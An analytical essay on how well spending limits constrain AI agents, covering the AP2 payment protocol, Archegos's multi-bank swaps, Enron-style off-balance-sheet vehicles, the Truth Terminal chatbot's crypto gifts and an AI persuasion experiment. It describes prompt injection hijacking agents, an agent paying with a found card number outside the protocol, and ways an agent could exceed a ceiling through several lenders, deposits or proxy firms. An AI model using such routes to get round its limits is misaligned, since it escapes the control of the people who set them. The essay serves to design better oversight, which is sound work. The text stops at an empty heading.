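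The notation for amounts is not yet consistent. Amount ranges are defined in whole cents, so $500 should appear as 50000, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget example gives $1,000 as 1000.00. A wallet that interpreted 50000 as dollars would accept a payment of $50,000. Testing would probably catch such a mistake, but the ceiling depends on everyone reading the number the same way.

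### A purchase under a $500 limit

Suppose the clinic with the water pump needs a new controller for it. The manager signs open mandates that let the agent buy one controller within a week for at most $500, choosing between two models and two suppliers. The agent finds one for $480 including delivery. It signs a closed payment mandate for 48000 cents, and the wallet confirms that the amount is below the limit of 50000 and that the supplier is on the list. The wallet issues the token, the supplier checks the model, and the payment goes through. If the price had been $520, the wallet would have refused before any money moved. The agent could then look for a cheaper offer or ask the manager to approve the higher price directly.

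Now suppose a faulty agent orders a controller from both suppliers at once, for $960 in total, with each payment under $500. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed, but it relies on the agent's software to follow this rule. The documentation suggests having ordinary code control the agent's signing key, and it allows, but does not require, wallets, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates. Without those safeguards, the two orders could overspend in the same way as Khan's sub-agents that read one balance at the same moment.

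For a budget that covers repeated payments, AP2 requires whoever evaluates the budget to add each approved amount to a running total. At least one product that checks AP2 mandates, Farigate, doesn't do this yet. It records budget and recurrence conditions as evidence, but its documentation lists enforcement as future work.

In Visa's scheme for AI agents, Intelligent Commerce, the agent uses Visa's service to register a "purchase intent" that includes spending limits once the customer has enrolled a card, according to CyberSource, a payments company that Visa owns. In AP2, by contrast, the agent carries a signed document to each company that has to check it. The fields that Visa Acceptance Solutions lists for a purchase intent include an amount called a "decline threshold" and a time when the permission ends. Visa's arrangement should make it easier to keep a running total, because one service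 receives the instruction and can match later payments to it. But the limit depends on a single company's service, whereas AP2 is meant to work with any wallet, seller or means of payment.

### The case for signed limits, and the criticisms

AP2's designers assume that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks an agent. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and require ordinary code, not a language model, to do the checking. A hijacked agent might buy the worse of the two controllers, but it couldn't make the wallet pay $5,000 for it.

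This protection has two weaknesses. AP2 allows one company to play several or all of the roles, so the firm that sells the agent may also run the wallet that checks the agent. And an agent that finds the clinic's card number in a file could use it to pay outside the protocol, much as the Codex session used the key it found.

Signed limits also leave a record that can be checked later. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, notes that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need information on what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether it stayed within those limits. If the supplier sends the wrong controller, or the manager denies having approved one, the card network can compare the complaint with the signed mandates and receipts. But AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these records, how they retrieve them or how disputes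 are decided. Mastercard's comparable format, Verifiable Intent, also leaves out dispute resolution, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

The companies involved in an ordinary card payment don't routinely tell each other what the customer authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing that information. Until companies adopt something like it, a bank may have to judge a disputed purchase without seeing the customer's spending limit.

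Critics have concentrated on what happens before the signature. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) argues that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if somebody has manipulated the information that shaped it. Tool results and messages between agents arrive before anyone signs, and the signatures don't protect them. An attacker could, for instance, plant a false review that makes the agent propose only one overpriced supplier. AP2's documentation acknowledges that an agent may choose badly but says the conditions still limit the worst outcome. This is a good answer for money that the agent pays straight away, but a weaker one if the manipulation affects the conditions themselves, because the agent drafts them and the user may approve them without much thought.

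Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports related doubts from speakers at a FIDO conference. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a face verification company, worries about agents that have a valid sign-in although nobody has verified the specific action they are about to take. AP2 addresses this with the trusted surface, where the user approves a particular mandate instead of just logging in. Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency NIST warned of "consent exhaustion", in which people face so many requests that they stop reading them. Open mandates reduce the number of requests, but each approval then covers more.

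Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, noted at the same conference that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, and she expects that lasting trust will need regulation. AP2 does not replace legal protection, since its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks work out who is liable, not to decide liability itself. Little public evidence so far shows how well the limits work in practice. AP2's sample agents use mock payment companies, so they show that the steps work together but not how often the limits fail.

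### Four purchases that can exceed the limit

AP2 checks a payment against the maximum, but a purchase can create obligations beyond that payment. The closed payment mandate has a single field for the amount, and version 0.2 has no separate rules for deposits, loans or refundable holds. The table applies AP2's ordinary rules to four purchases that the clinic's agent might make under a $500 limit.

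| Purchase | Most the clinic could owe | Amount in the signed payment record | When someone would notice the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pump, with a $200 deposit and $700 due on delivery | $900 | $200 | When the supplier asks for the balance |
| A monitoring service at $45 a month for a year | $540 | $45 each month | In month 12 if the wallet keeps a running total, otherwise on a card statement |
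| A $900 pump on a pay-later loan, with four repayments of $225 | $900 | $900 or $225, depending on what the agent presents as the payment | At once if the record shows the full price, otherwise as late as the third repayment |
| A drill rented for $120, with a $400 refundable hold | $520 | $520 or $120, depending on whether it includes the hold | At once if it includes the hold, otherwise when the shop keeps the deposit |

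In the deposit case, the supplier's signed checkout may well state the full $900 from the start. But the wallet, which applies the limit, needs only the $200 payment mandate and the code computed from the checkout, because AP2 gives each company only the data it needs. The supplier knows about the $900 but has no duty to compare it with the $500 limit. When the balance falls due, the agent can't reuse the old mandate, so the manager has to approve a new payment and learns the full price. By then the clinic may have a binding contract. It can refuse to pay and perhaps lose the deposit, but the payment limit can't undo the agreement.

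AP2 handles the subscription better if the manager sets the right conditions. With monthly payments and a $500 budget, the first eleven $45 payments total $495, and the wallet should refuse the twelfth. With only an amount range of $500 and permission to pay monthly, every payment would pass. Refusing a payment doesn't end the clinic's contract with the service, so the clinic may still owe the last month.

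Many services store the customer's card and charge it themselves instead of waiting for an agent to pay. Visa Acceptance Solutions' *Credentialed Transactions Developer Guide* requires sellers who do this to obtain consent, explain how they will use the card details and tell the card issuer that they have stored them. It doesn't require them to compare later charges with the limit the customer gave an agent. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* adds that sellers, too, find it harder to know whether a customer authorised a purchase when one set of instructions can lead to purchases weeks or months later.

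Whether the wallet blocks the pay-later loan depends on what the agent presents as the payment. If the lender pays the supplier $900 and the mandate records that sum, the wallet rejects it. If the agent signs up with the lender first and uses AP2 only for the repayments, the first $225 passes. A wallet that added the repayments together would block the third, which brings the total to $675, but by then the pump would have arrived months earlier. The manager can prevent some of this by listing the permitted means of payment, such as only the clinic's debit card. But the agent could still fill in a lender's application form outside the protocol, and several lenders could each see only their own loan, as the banks that lent to the investment firm Archegos did.

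The refundable hold can cause the opposite mistake if the shop asks for $520 and the wallet refuses a rental that would probably have cost $120. Under a budget for repeated payments, a $400 hold that the wallet had approved as a payment would also count towards the total, and AP2's rule adds approved amounts but makes no provision for subtracting refunds. The agent could then run out of allowance even though most of the clinic's money had been refunded. If the shop takes the hold separately, outside the mandate, the limit does not apply to it, and the clinic learns of the excess only if the drill comes back broken.

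AP2 could support a stricter limit because its rules let developers define new conditions. A new condition could require the seller's checkout to state everything the buyer might owe and the wallet to compare that sum with the maximum. A wallet must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as unmet, so an older wallet would refuse the purchase instead of ignoring the new rule. But the wallet would have to see more of the checkout, which would reduce the buyer's privacy, and sellers would have to state their terms honestly. Some agreements, such as those for services that charge by use, have no fixed total to state.

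### When the agent hires someone

Effects are even harder to infer from a payment limit when the agent buys work. Suppose the clinic's agent pays a drilling firm $450 for half a day. The firm arrives with a rig worth $80,000, three employees and a tank of diesel bought on credit. Own-account and committed use are both $450, within the limit. The limit would have stopped the agent from buying the rig, but it doesn't stop the agent from having the same rig drill a hole in the wrong place.

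In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs, a version of Anthropic's Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Under its instructions, it could pay Andon Labs staff by the hour for physical work such as restocking. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with a little under $800. That balance measures how well the agent managed its money, but it leaves out the staff's tools, transport and training, because the agent paid only for their time. The experiment was small, and its organisers had chosen the workers in advance, so it is weak evidence about what an agent could arrange on an open labour market.

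Firms can hire out machines as well as people. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a Singapore pilot of Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard introduced in June 2026. A business sets its agent's spending limits and permitted purchases, and Mastercard's system enforces them when the agent pays. In the pilot, an agent bought digital services within such limits. Each transaction leaves an auditable record, which would help the business check its bill but not the computing behind it.

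Contractors can also hire others. If the drilling firm hires an electrician, it pays with its own money under its own approvals, so the electrician's fee is not a share of the clinic's $500, and the rule for dividing a budget among sub-agents doesn't apply. AP2 covers only the clinic's payment to the firm. The protocol's current version also doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another.

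A job can also cost more than the agreed fee. If the drillers hit rock and their contract lets them charge for extra hours, they may send a second bill for $300 after they finish. The wallet can block that payment, but the clinic has already had the work and probably owes the money. A fixed-price contract would remove this risk, though the firm may charge more for it. The checkout mandate is a better way for the manager to limit what a hired firm does, since it can name the permitted firms and a specific service, such as "inspect the well" instead of "half a day of drilling".

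## Archegos: borrowing through several banks that each saw one part

An agent that takes out pay-later loans with several lenders could owe far more than any of them knows. In 2021, a dozen banks had a similar problem with Archegos Capital Management, a family office (a firm that invests one rich family's money) founded by the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. In a year, its positions grew from about $10 billion to more than $160 billion, mostly through contracts with banks that each limited their own dealings with it. It collapsed in under a week in late March.

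The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Hwang and three colleagues the next year. The first three rows below come from the SEC's *Complaint* (2022). The last row gives the figures that Archegos told its banks the night before they declared it in default, taken from Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), the Swiss bank's inquiry into its own losses. Gross exposure is the sum of bets on rising prices and bets on falling ones.

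| Date | Capital | Gross exposure | Exposure per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion | $6.40 |
| 1 January 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion | $7.00 |
| 22 March 2021 | over $36 billion | over $160 billion | about $4.40 |
| 25 March 2021 | $9–10 billion | $120 billion | $12–13 |

Archegos looked safer on 22 March than in January by the ratio in the last column, although its exposure had tripled. Most of the new capital must have been gains on the same few stocks, and the SEC alleges that Archegos's own buying was pushing their prices up. Archegos would not have exceeded a ceiling of, say, eight dollars of exposure per dollar of capital until the stocks fell.

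### How a total return swap works

Archegos built most of its positions with total return swaps. Credit Suisse's report gives the example of an investor who has $5,000 and wants the gains and losses on $25,000 of a stock. The investor could borrow $20,000 and buy the shares. With a swap, the investor deposits the $5,000 with a bank, which agrees to pay any rise in the stock's value above $25,000. In return, the investor pays the bank interest and the amount of any fall below $25,000. The bank usually buys $25,000 of the shares, so its gain on them covers what it owes the investor.

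If the shares rise to $28,000, the investor makes $3,000 before interest, a 60% return on the deposit, and if they fall to $22,000, the investor loses $3,000. These gains and losses are the same as with a loan, but the bank holds the shares and the investor hasn't formally borrowed anything. Committed use is still $25,000, because the investor has promised to cover the whole loss if the stock becomes worthless.

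Gains can then pay for more swaps. Suppose the shares rise to $30,000 and the bank pays out the $5,000 gain, which the investor deposits at a second bank for another $25,000 swap. The investor now has $55,000 of exposure and $10,000 of capital. A 10% fall in the stock would cost $5,500, but a 20% fall would cost $11,000, more than the investor has, so a bank would bear part of the loss. This can happen even if both banks follow their own rules.

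Archegos's contracts with Credit Suisse made matters worse in two ways. The deposit stayed fixed in dollars as the stock rose, so in the example the first bank's $5,000 would cover only 16.7% of a position that had grown to $30,000. In 2019 Credit Suisse also cut Archegos's standard deposit from an average of about 20% to 7.5%, a rate at which $5,000 supports almost $67,000 of stock.

### Why the positions stayed out of public filings

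American law requires investors to disclose when they own more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. An investor counts as an owner if it has the power to vote or sell the shares, and an ordinary swap gives the client neither power. According to the SEC, Archegos generally switched from shares to swaps when its holding in a company approached 5%, and its staff circulated a daily report to make sure it stayed below that threshold. Family offices were also exempt from many of the reports that hedge funds have to file.

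By late March 2021, Archegos held shares and swaps equivalent to more than half of the outstanding shares of the media company ViacomCBS and more than 70% of those of GSX Techedu, a Chinese online tutoring company. Public records listed the banks as large holders because they had bought the shares underlying the swaps.

In February 2021 an employee at one bank noticed from those records that GSX's disclosed holders were mostly banks, as would happen if a single client had swaps with all of them, and worried that Archegos might hold almost 20% of the company. Archegos's head trader, William Tomita, gave the impression that the other banks held their shares for other clients' swaps, and the bank agreed to let Archegos buy more. Archegos's position was actually about 59% of the company.

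### What each bank could check

Each bank set its own deposit requirement and its own limit on exposure to Archegos, often with a cap for each company's stock. When Archegos reached a cap, it asked for a higher one or looked for another bank. In one case, when a bank had reached its cap on GSX swaps across its clients, Hwang persuaded another investment firm to move its GSX position to a different bank, which freed room for Archegos. The first bank was still within its cap, but Archegos's total position had grown.

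Some banks did try to limit the total. One required Archegos to state, with every swap, that its shares and swaps together came to less than 5% of the company's stock. Archegos made a similar promise to another bank, with a limit of 5% that the two sides raised to 20% in December 2020. These limits covered the right quantity, but only Archegos had the figures to check them, and the SEC alleges that its statements were false. Archegos also repeatedly told banks that its largest position was about 35% of its capital. In November 2020, when it told one bank 30%, its ViacomCBS position was 98% of its capital.

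Besides being misled by false statements, Credit Suisse was not enforcing the limits it could check by itself. In July 2020 the bank estimated that it could lose $828 million on Archegos in a market crash, against a limit of $250 million. In August it estimated that it could lose nearly $530 million if Archegos defaulted, against a limit of $20 million. The bank responded by testing Archegos against a milder crash, and early in 2021 it raised both limits. When risk staff suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion in deposits, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of accumulated gains.

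That reply points to a weakness in limits that lenders set separately. A bank that enforces its limit may lose the client to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to be lenient. The client can also use one bank's terms to bargain with another. Archegos had won its lower deposits in 2019 partly by citing another bank's rates.

Credit Suisse even knew something about Archegos's total positions. In December 2020, Archegos told the bank's risk department that its five largest bets on rising prices came to 175% of its capital. Internal barriers kept much of this kind of information from the staff who dealt with the client day to day, because traders might have exploited it. The report concludes that Archegos probably deceived the bank but that staff had ample reason to act anyway. Enforcing the limits would have reduced Credit Suisse's own loss, but it would not have capped Archegos's total positions,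 since a client with a dozen banks can stay within every bank's limit and still hold most of a company.

### The collapse and the criminal case

After the market closed on 22 March 2021, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell $3 billion of new shares, and its price fell about 10% the next day. Archegos responded by adding $2.6 billion of positions, mostly in stocks it already held. By the end of 24 March its capital had dropped from $36.2 billion to $16.9 billion. It had almost no cash left, and it expected its banks to demand $10.7 billion the next day. On the evening of 25 March it told its main banks the total size of its positions and asked them to hold off on declaring a default while it sold gradually. They refused, and Credit Suisse declared a default the next morning.

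The banks lost about $10 billion in total, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse, according to The Business Times' *Bank collusion probe in Archegos meltdown closes without charges in US*. The sentencing judge estimated the losses at over $9 billion across up to nine institutions, according to News4JAX's *Archegos hedge fund founder Bill Hwang gets 18 years in prison* (2024).

In July 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of racketeering conspiracy, securities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud, and convicted his finance chief, Patrick Halligan, of the same crimes except market manipulation. That November the judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison and ordered him to repay more than $9 billion, according to *Founder And Head Of Archegos Capital Management Bill Hwang Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Tomita and the chief risk officer, Scott Becker, had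 pleaded guilty and cooperated. Hwang applied for a presidential pardon in 2025, according to *Archegos’ Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud that cost banks $12b* (The Straits Times), and that December he asked the court to cancel the repayment order, according to *USA v. HWANG* (Law360).

The US Justice Department investigated whether the banks' emergency talks about selling Archegos's positions amounted to illegal price coordination, and closed the case in 2026 without charges. Lenders therefore have to be careful when adding up a shared client's debts, because a conversation that reveals the total may also help them agree on when to sell. A neutral body that collects the figures would avoid most of this problem.

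### Swap reporting and shareholder disclosure since 2021

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told regulators to have swaps reported to data repositories, central databases that regulators can search. But the SEC's reporting rule for swaps on individual stocks took effect only in November 2021, eight months after Archegos collapsed. The reports identify the parties, so the SEC can now in principle add up one firm's swaps across all its banks. The public sees the size and price of trades without names, and a bank still can't look up what its client owes elsewhere. The law sets no general ceiling on a firm's total, and someone at the SEC has to notice a large one and decide to act on it.

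Another proposal, made by the SEC in December 2021, would have required anyone with a very large swap position to disclose it publicly, generally by the next business day. Banks could then have seen the very large positions that their clients held through other banks. When the SEC brought its case against Archegos a few months later, its chair, Gary Gensler, said that the collapse underscored the need for more transparency in the swap market, as Fox Business' *Archegos owner Bill Hwang, former CFO charged with fraud* reports. Investment firms objected that rivals could copy their trades or bet against them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 without adopting it.

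The SEC did tighten the disclosure of large shareholdings in October 2023. Investors who cross 5% and may seek to influence the company now have five business days to report instead of ten calendar days, and they must describe any swaps they have on its shares. But the trigger is still ownership, so a firm that holds 4% of a company in shares and another 50% through ordinary cash-settled swaps would generally not have to file. Britain has counted derivatives that work like shares towards its disclosure thresholds since 2009, and the European Union has done so since 2015, so the same position in a company listed there should appear in public records.

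### Whose company is it?

A repository adds up what one firm owes to many lenders. It helps less when the firm borrows through a separate company, because the debt is then in that company's name. Accountants have long had to decide when to consolidate such a company, which means including its assets and debts in the accounts of the firm behind it.

The energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, shows what can happen when the rule is easy to satisfy. American accounting practice at the time let a company leave a special-purpose vehicle off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the vehicle and had put in money worth at least 3% of the vehicle's assets. A vehicle with $100 million of assets could carry $97 million of debt that did not appear in the company's accounts, even if the company had guaranteed much of it.

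Enron's vehicles did not always meet even this standard. An Enron employee ran Chewco, a vehicle set up in 1997, and much of its supposedly independent money came from a bank loan partly secured by cash from an Enron partnership. When Enron corrected its accounts to include Chewco and the partnership Chewco had invested in, its debt rose by $711 million for 1997 alone and its profit over four years fell by about $405 million. The 3% was easy to calculate, but it was little evidence of independence unless somebody traced where the money had come from.

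American rule-makers responded in 2003 with a test based on exposure. The party that would bear most of a vehicle's expected losses, or receive most of its gains, generally had to consolidate it. The international standard, IFRS 10, followed in 2011, after the financial crisis had revealed more off-balance-sheet vehicles. It applies in most large economies outside the United States and uses a test based on control. A company consolidates an entity if it has power over the activities that most affect the entity's returns, is exposed to those returns, and can use its power to change them.

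Suppose a manufacturer sells $100 million of unpaid customer invoices to a new company whose shares belong to a charitable trust. The company's founding documents settle everything in advance except what to do when a customer defaults, which the manufacturer decides. The manufacturer also bears the first $10 million of losses. Handling defaults is the only activity that can change the company's results much, so the manufacturer has power over the company, is exposed to its results, and can use that power to affect its own losses. Under IFRS 10, it must include the whole $100 million of invoices in its consolidated accounts, along with the debt that paid for them.

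Now suppose the manufacturer wants to keep a similar vehicle out of its accounts. It gives every decision about unpaid invoices to an independent manager whom it can't dismiss or instruct. An outside investor puts in $3 million, and banks lend $97 million against the manufacturer's guarantee. The manufacturer may still bear most of a bad loss, but it does not consolidate the vehicle under IFRS 10 because it has no power over it. The American rule of 2003 would have required consolidation if most of the expected losses fell on the guarantee. The United States added a power requirement in 2009, so the result there would now probably be the same as under IFRS 10.

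That result is easier to defend than Enron's. The manufacturer must still record a liability for the guarantee and disclose the most it could lose, so the risk still appears in its accounts. It has also given up control, and a sponsor that tries to keep control through a side agreement defeats the purpose of the design. An auditor has to look for such agreements, which takes more judgement than checking for 3%.

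### An AI plan with several lenders or a company it doesn't own

Suppose the clinic allows its agent to borrow at most $10,000, and the agent borrows $4,000 from each of five lenders. Each lender sees only a loan below the ceiling, but the clinic owes $20,000. To check the total, the clinic would need the lenders to report to one register under one identifier for the clinic, because two sub-agents with separate accounts could otherwise look like two borrowers. The register would also have to approve each loan before the money moves, since a report filed afterwards, as with swaps, would only show how far the agent had already exceeded the ceiling. If the lenders won't take part, the clinic could instead limit the agent to one lender and block the others through its payment gateway.

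Control matters when the agent works through someone else's company. Suppose it persuades a volunteer to start a drilling firm, in which the clinic owns no shares, and the firm borrows $50,000 for a rig. If the contract lets the agent decide where the firm drills and gives the clinic the water, the loan should count towards the plan's ceiling, for much the same reason that the manufacturer has to consolidate the invoice company. If the volunteer runs the firm independently, serves other customers and can turn the agent down, only what the clinic has paid, promised or guaranteed should count.

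The difficult case is a volunteer who is free to refuse but does whatever the agent's emails suggest. Power under IFRS 10 starts from rights, such as votes or contract terms, and the agent has none. Accountants may also consider whether somebody is in practice acting on a company's behalf, and a reviewer could similarly check whether the volunteer has ever refused or changed what the agent proposed. A firm that started last week will have no such decisions, so a cautious reviewer would count its resources toward the agent's ceiling until it does.

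## Truth Terminal: a chatbot that was given money

Strangers have already given one AI system far more than the clinic's imaginary agent received. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from New Zealand, put on the social network X in June 2024. It had almost no money to spend then, but by early 2025 its cryptocurrency wallet held tokens worth at least $50 million on paper, mostly because people had sent them to it.

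Ayrey made the bot by training Llama, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, on his conversations with Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) describes the software that lets the bot browse the web, read its feed on X and draft replies. Ayrey must approve anything before it is posted. The posts mixed jokes and musings about AI with a mock religion based on "goatse", a notoriously crude picture from the early web.

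### A $50,000 grant

The bot's first large donor was Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of the events on LessWrong, traces his interest to an image Ayrey posted of what the bot said it would do with $5 million. Andreessen and the bot then negotiated publicly on X in the second week of July 2024. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, Andreessen suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what the bot needed. It listed its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for tuning the model, and $20,000 to $30,000 as a reserve in case it lost the ability to make money. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. Walker reports that he later called it a "no-strings attached grant".

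During the same exchange, the bot said it planned to launch a crypto token that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy. That remark may help explain a mistake that spread three months later.

### A token that somebody else made

According to the LessWrong reconstruction, the bot posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus at 10:11 pm on 10 October 2024. At 11:17 pm an X user showed it a new token, GOAT, named after the species. At 1:16 am Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token, and twelve minutes later it said yes. The total value of all GOAT tokens soon rose from $4,000 at launch to $19 million, according to Squiffs in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*.

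Many retellings claimed that the bot had created GOAT, a memecoin. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) corrected this, noting that Ayrey had said neither he nor the bot made it. Horowitz and Andreessen's podcast episode note, *Truth Terminal* (2024), also credits an anonymous developer. Memecoins are tokens based on a joke or a celebrity, with no business behind them. Holders often send some to the celebrity, hoping for an endorsement that will raise the price.

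Lazar (2024) reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* that an X user invited the bot to post a wallet address so that people could send it GOAT, and the bot replied with one. By 15 October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT and some other tokens, together worth $656,000, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). Five days later, a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts made traders suspect that a person was writing them, and GOAT's price fell by nearly 60%, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*.

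| Date in 2024 | Price of one GOAT | Value of 1.93 million GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | $0.33 | $635,000 |
| 20 October | $0.52 | $1 million |
| 21 October, at the lowest point | $0.21 | $405,000 |
| 25 October | $0.70 | $1.35 million |

GOAT's total market value passed $1 billion in November and had dropped to about $80 million by October 2025. Walker gives two figures for the wallet's peak in 2025, $50 million and $66 million, without explaining the difference. GOAT can't account for much of either. *Slop World*, a profile of Ayrey in the newsletter Pirate Wires, puts GOAT's highest market value at $1.3 billion, and at that point 1.93 million tokens would have been worth only about $2.5 million. Most of the rest probably came from later gifts. According to the profile, fans and scammers made thousands of tokens in the bot's honour and donated some to its wallet, hoping the attention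 would raise their value.

### What a spending ceiling would have recorded

Suppose Ayrey had given the bot a ceiling of $1,000 for its first four months. Its own-account use would have been the cost of producing and posting short messages, often dozens a day. Nobody has published a figure, but it would probably have been under the ceiling. There are no reports that the bot borrowed anything or promised to pay anyone, so its committed use would have been the same. If the plan induced all of Andreessen's $50,000 and the $656,000 in the wallet, contributed use was about $706,000 by 15 October.

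The Defiant reports that Ayrey himself held another 1.25 million GOAT, worth $490,000 at the time, and Walker reports that people had sent tokens to Ayrey's wallet as well as the bot's. If Ayrey spent that money on the project, it would serve the plan as much as the tokens in the bot's wallet, but a monitor that watched only the bot's wallet would miss it.

GOAT's market value, over $300 million by 15 October, doesn't belong in any of these measures. It is the latest price multiplied by every token in existence, and the people who bought GOAT paid the sellers, not the bot. But it does show that a reviewer could not have relied on the ceiling to keep the bot's effects small, because a few posts helped to create a market in which thousands of people gained or lost money.

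Whether the tokens were gifts is also debatable. A portfolio manager with a financial interest in GOAT told Unchained that the bot could promote the token without paid influencers. If senders expected publicity in return, the tokens look more like payment for advertising, and a ceiling that counted only gifts would exclude them. Counting everything that arrives from outside the budget avoids that question, though the ledger should count each sum only once. If the bot spent $10,000 of Andreessen's money and the ledger recorded both the gift and the purchase, the total would be $60,000 instead of $50,000.

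### How much the chatbot did

Ayrey had a great deal of control over the bot. He told reporters in July that he filtered its posts for bigotry and dangerous information, and Lazar adds that he chose which posts it replied to. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, Ayrey describes choosing among several continuations of the model's text and following the ones he found novel. He also controlled the wallet. Protos concludes that Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey, who could change or shut down the bot whenever he liked.

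Ayrey, however, says that the bot writes all its own posts and that he doesn't insert messages into its prompts. He told Walker that he asked it about GOAT several times and approved the endorsement because basically every answer was in favour. If so, his choice among the answers made little difference, though he still decided to ask the question and publish the reply. The Information reported that the bot promoted the token without prompting from Ayrey, which is hard to reconcile with the question he asked it twelve minutes before the endorsement.

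The traders also influenced the bot. Squiffs writes that people who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing the token, and *Slop World* reports that the bot once posted about a token because a user had threatened to throw it into a bath with a microwave. Ayrey told Agnew that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. Most of the evidence about who influenced whom comes from Ayrey, who had a financial interest in the story. The full logs, including the drafts he rejected, would be much better evidence.

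A reviewer who only wants to enforce a ceiling doesn't need to settle whether Ayrey's choices or the model's words attracted the tokens. Ayrey was carrying out the plan, so the tokens count toward the ceiling either way. The question matters more for anyone who cites the case as proof of what AI systems can do unaided, and the case is weak evidence for that.

Every post had to pass through Ayrey, so his approval was also a kind of gateway. But he was checking for offensive or dangerous text and, in the case of GOAT, for whether the model's answers were consistent. He could not have learned from either check how much money the endorsement might bring in. He later added a filter that reduced the bot's crypto interactions.

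### Whether a gift was induced

The figure of $706,000 rests on the assumption that the plan induced every gift. But Andreessen proposed a grant before the bot listed its needs, so its requests may have affected the amount more than the decision to give. An investigator would want his private messages with Ayrey and some evidence of whether he would have funded the project without the conversation, though even Andreessen may not know that. Walker reports Ayrey's claim that Andreessen first checked privately whether the bot was autonomous, which suggests that giving money to an AI was part of the appeal.

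The GOAT transfers are easier to study because a public blockchain records the time, amount and sending address of each one. An investigator could compare how many tokens arrived before and after the endorsement and after each later post about GOAT. People couldn't send the first tokens until the bot published its address, but the same is true of any donation page, so this reveals little about why they gave. An investigator could also compare Truth Terminal with similar bots. Lazar mentions Fi, an AI account on X that also had a token launched in its honour, though that token didn't take off. But Fi may have differed from Truth Terminal in many ways, so this one case proves little.

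An experiment would give a clearer answer. Suppose an AI system has a list of 2,000 possible donors and sends its appeal to a random half of them. If the people who received it give $9,000 and the others give $2,000, the appeal induced about $7,000. This doesn't identify which donors would have given anyway, but only the total matters for a ceiling. The method doesn't work for a single large donor such as Andreessen.

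### A controlled test with professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran an experiment of this kind. Their preprint, first posted in June 2026, reports four studies with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people whom an AI model or a human tried to persuade. Three of the studies were about British policy questions. The researchers measured how far each conversation moved people's views on a 100-point scale, and compared the AI models with several groups:

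| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

In the fourth study, each participant could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 1,528 people to talk to Claude Opus 4.6, which they had instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, and 1,019 to talk to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. Another 341 had a neutral chat with an AI model. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

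Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p, both compared with the neutral chat. The difference of 14.7p has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and its donors also gave more.

Given these figures, a spending ceiling would do little to restrain such a system. Suppose each chat costs 5p in computing. Then £100 would pay for 2,000 chats and, if the effect held, bring in about £426 in extra donations. The same £100 would pay a canvasser for about 43 minutes, enough for four chats of typical length, which would bring in about 26p in extra donations.

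A limit on the length and speed of messages might work better. In the policy studies, the AI models usually wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' pace, about 50 words every 90 seconds, the models lost their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers conclude that the advantage comes mostly from the volume of information. They didn't test this limit on donations, and they cite earlier work in which dense information did less to move people to political action.

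The experiment removes two of the main doubts about Truth Terminal. Claude held the conversations live, so nobody was choosing its best replies, and the neutral chats show what people would have given without an appeal. But the sums were tiny, and the participants were paid volunteers giving money they had just received to a well-known charity, not to the AI system. The researchers also supplied the audience, whereas a system working by itself would have to find people willing to talk to it for ten minutes. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave. So current systems can probably raise small gifts from people who are already listening, but the study doesn't show that one could get $50,000 from an investor.

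### Possible rules for gifts

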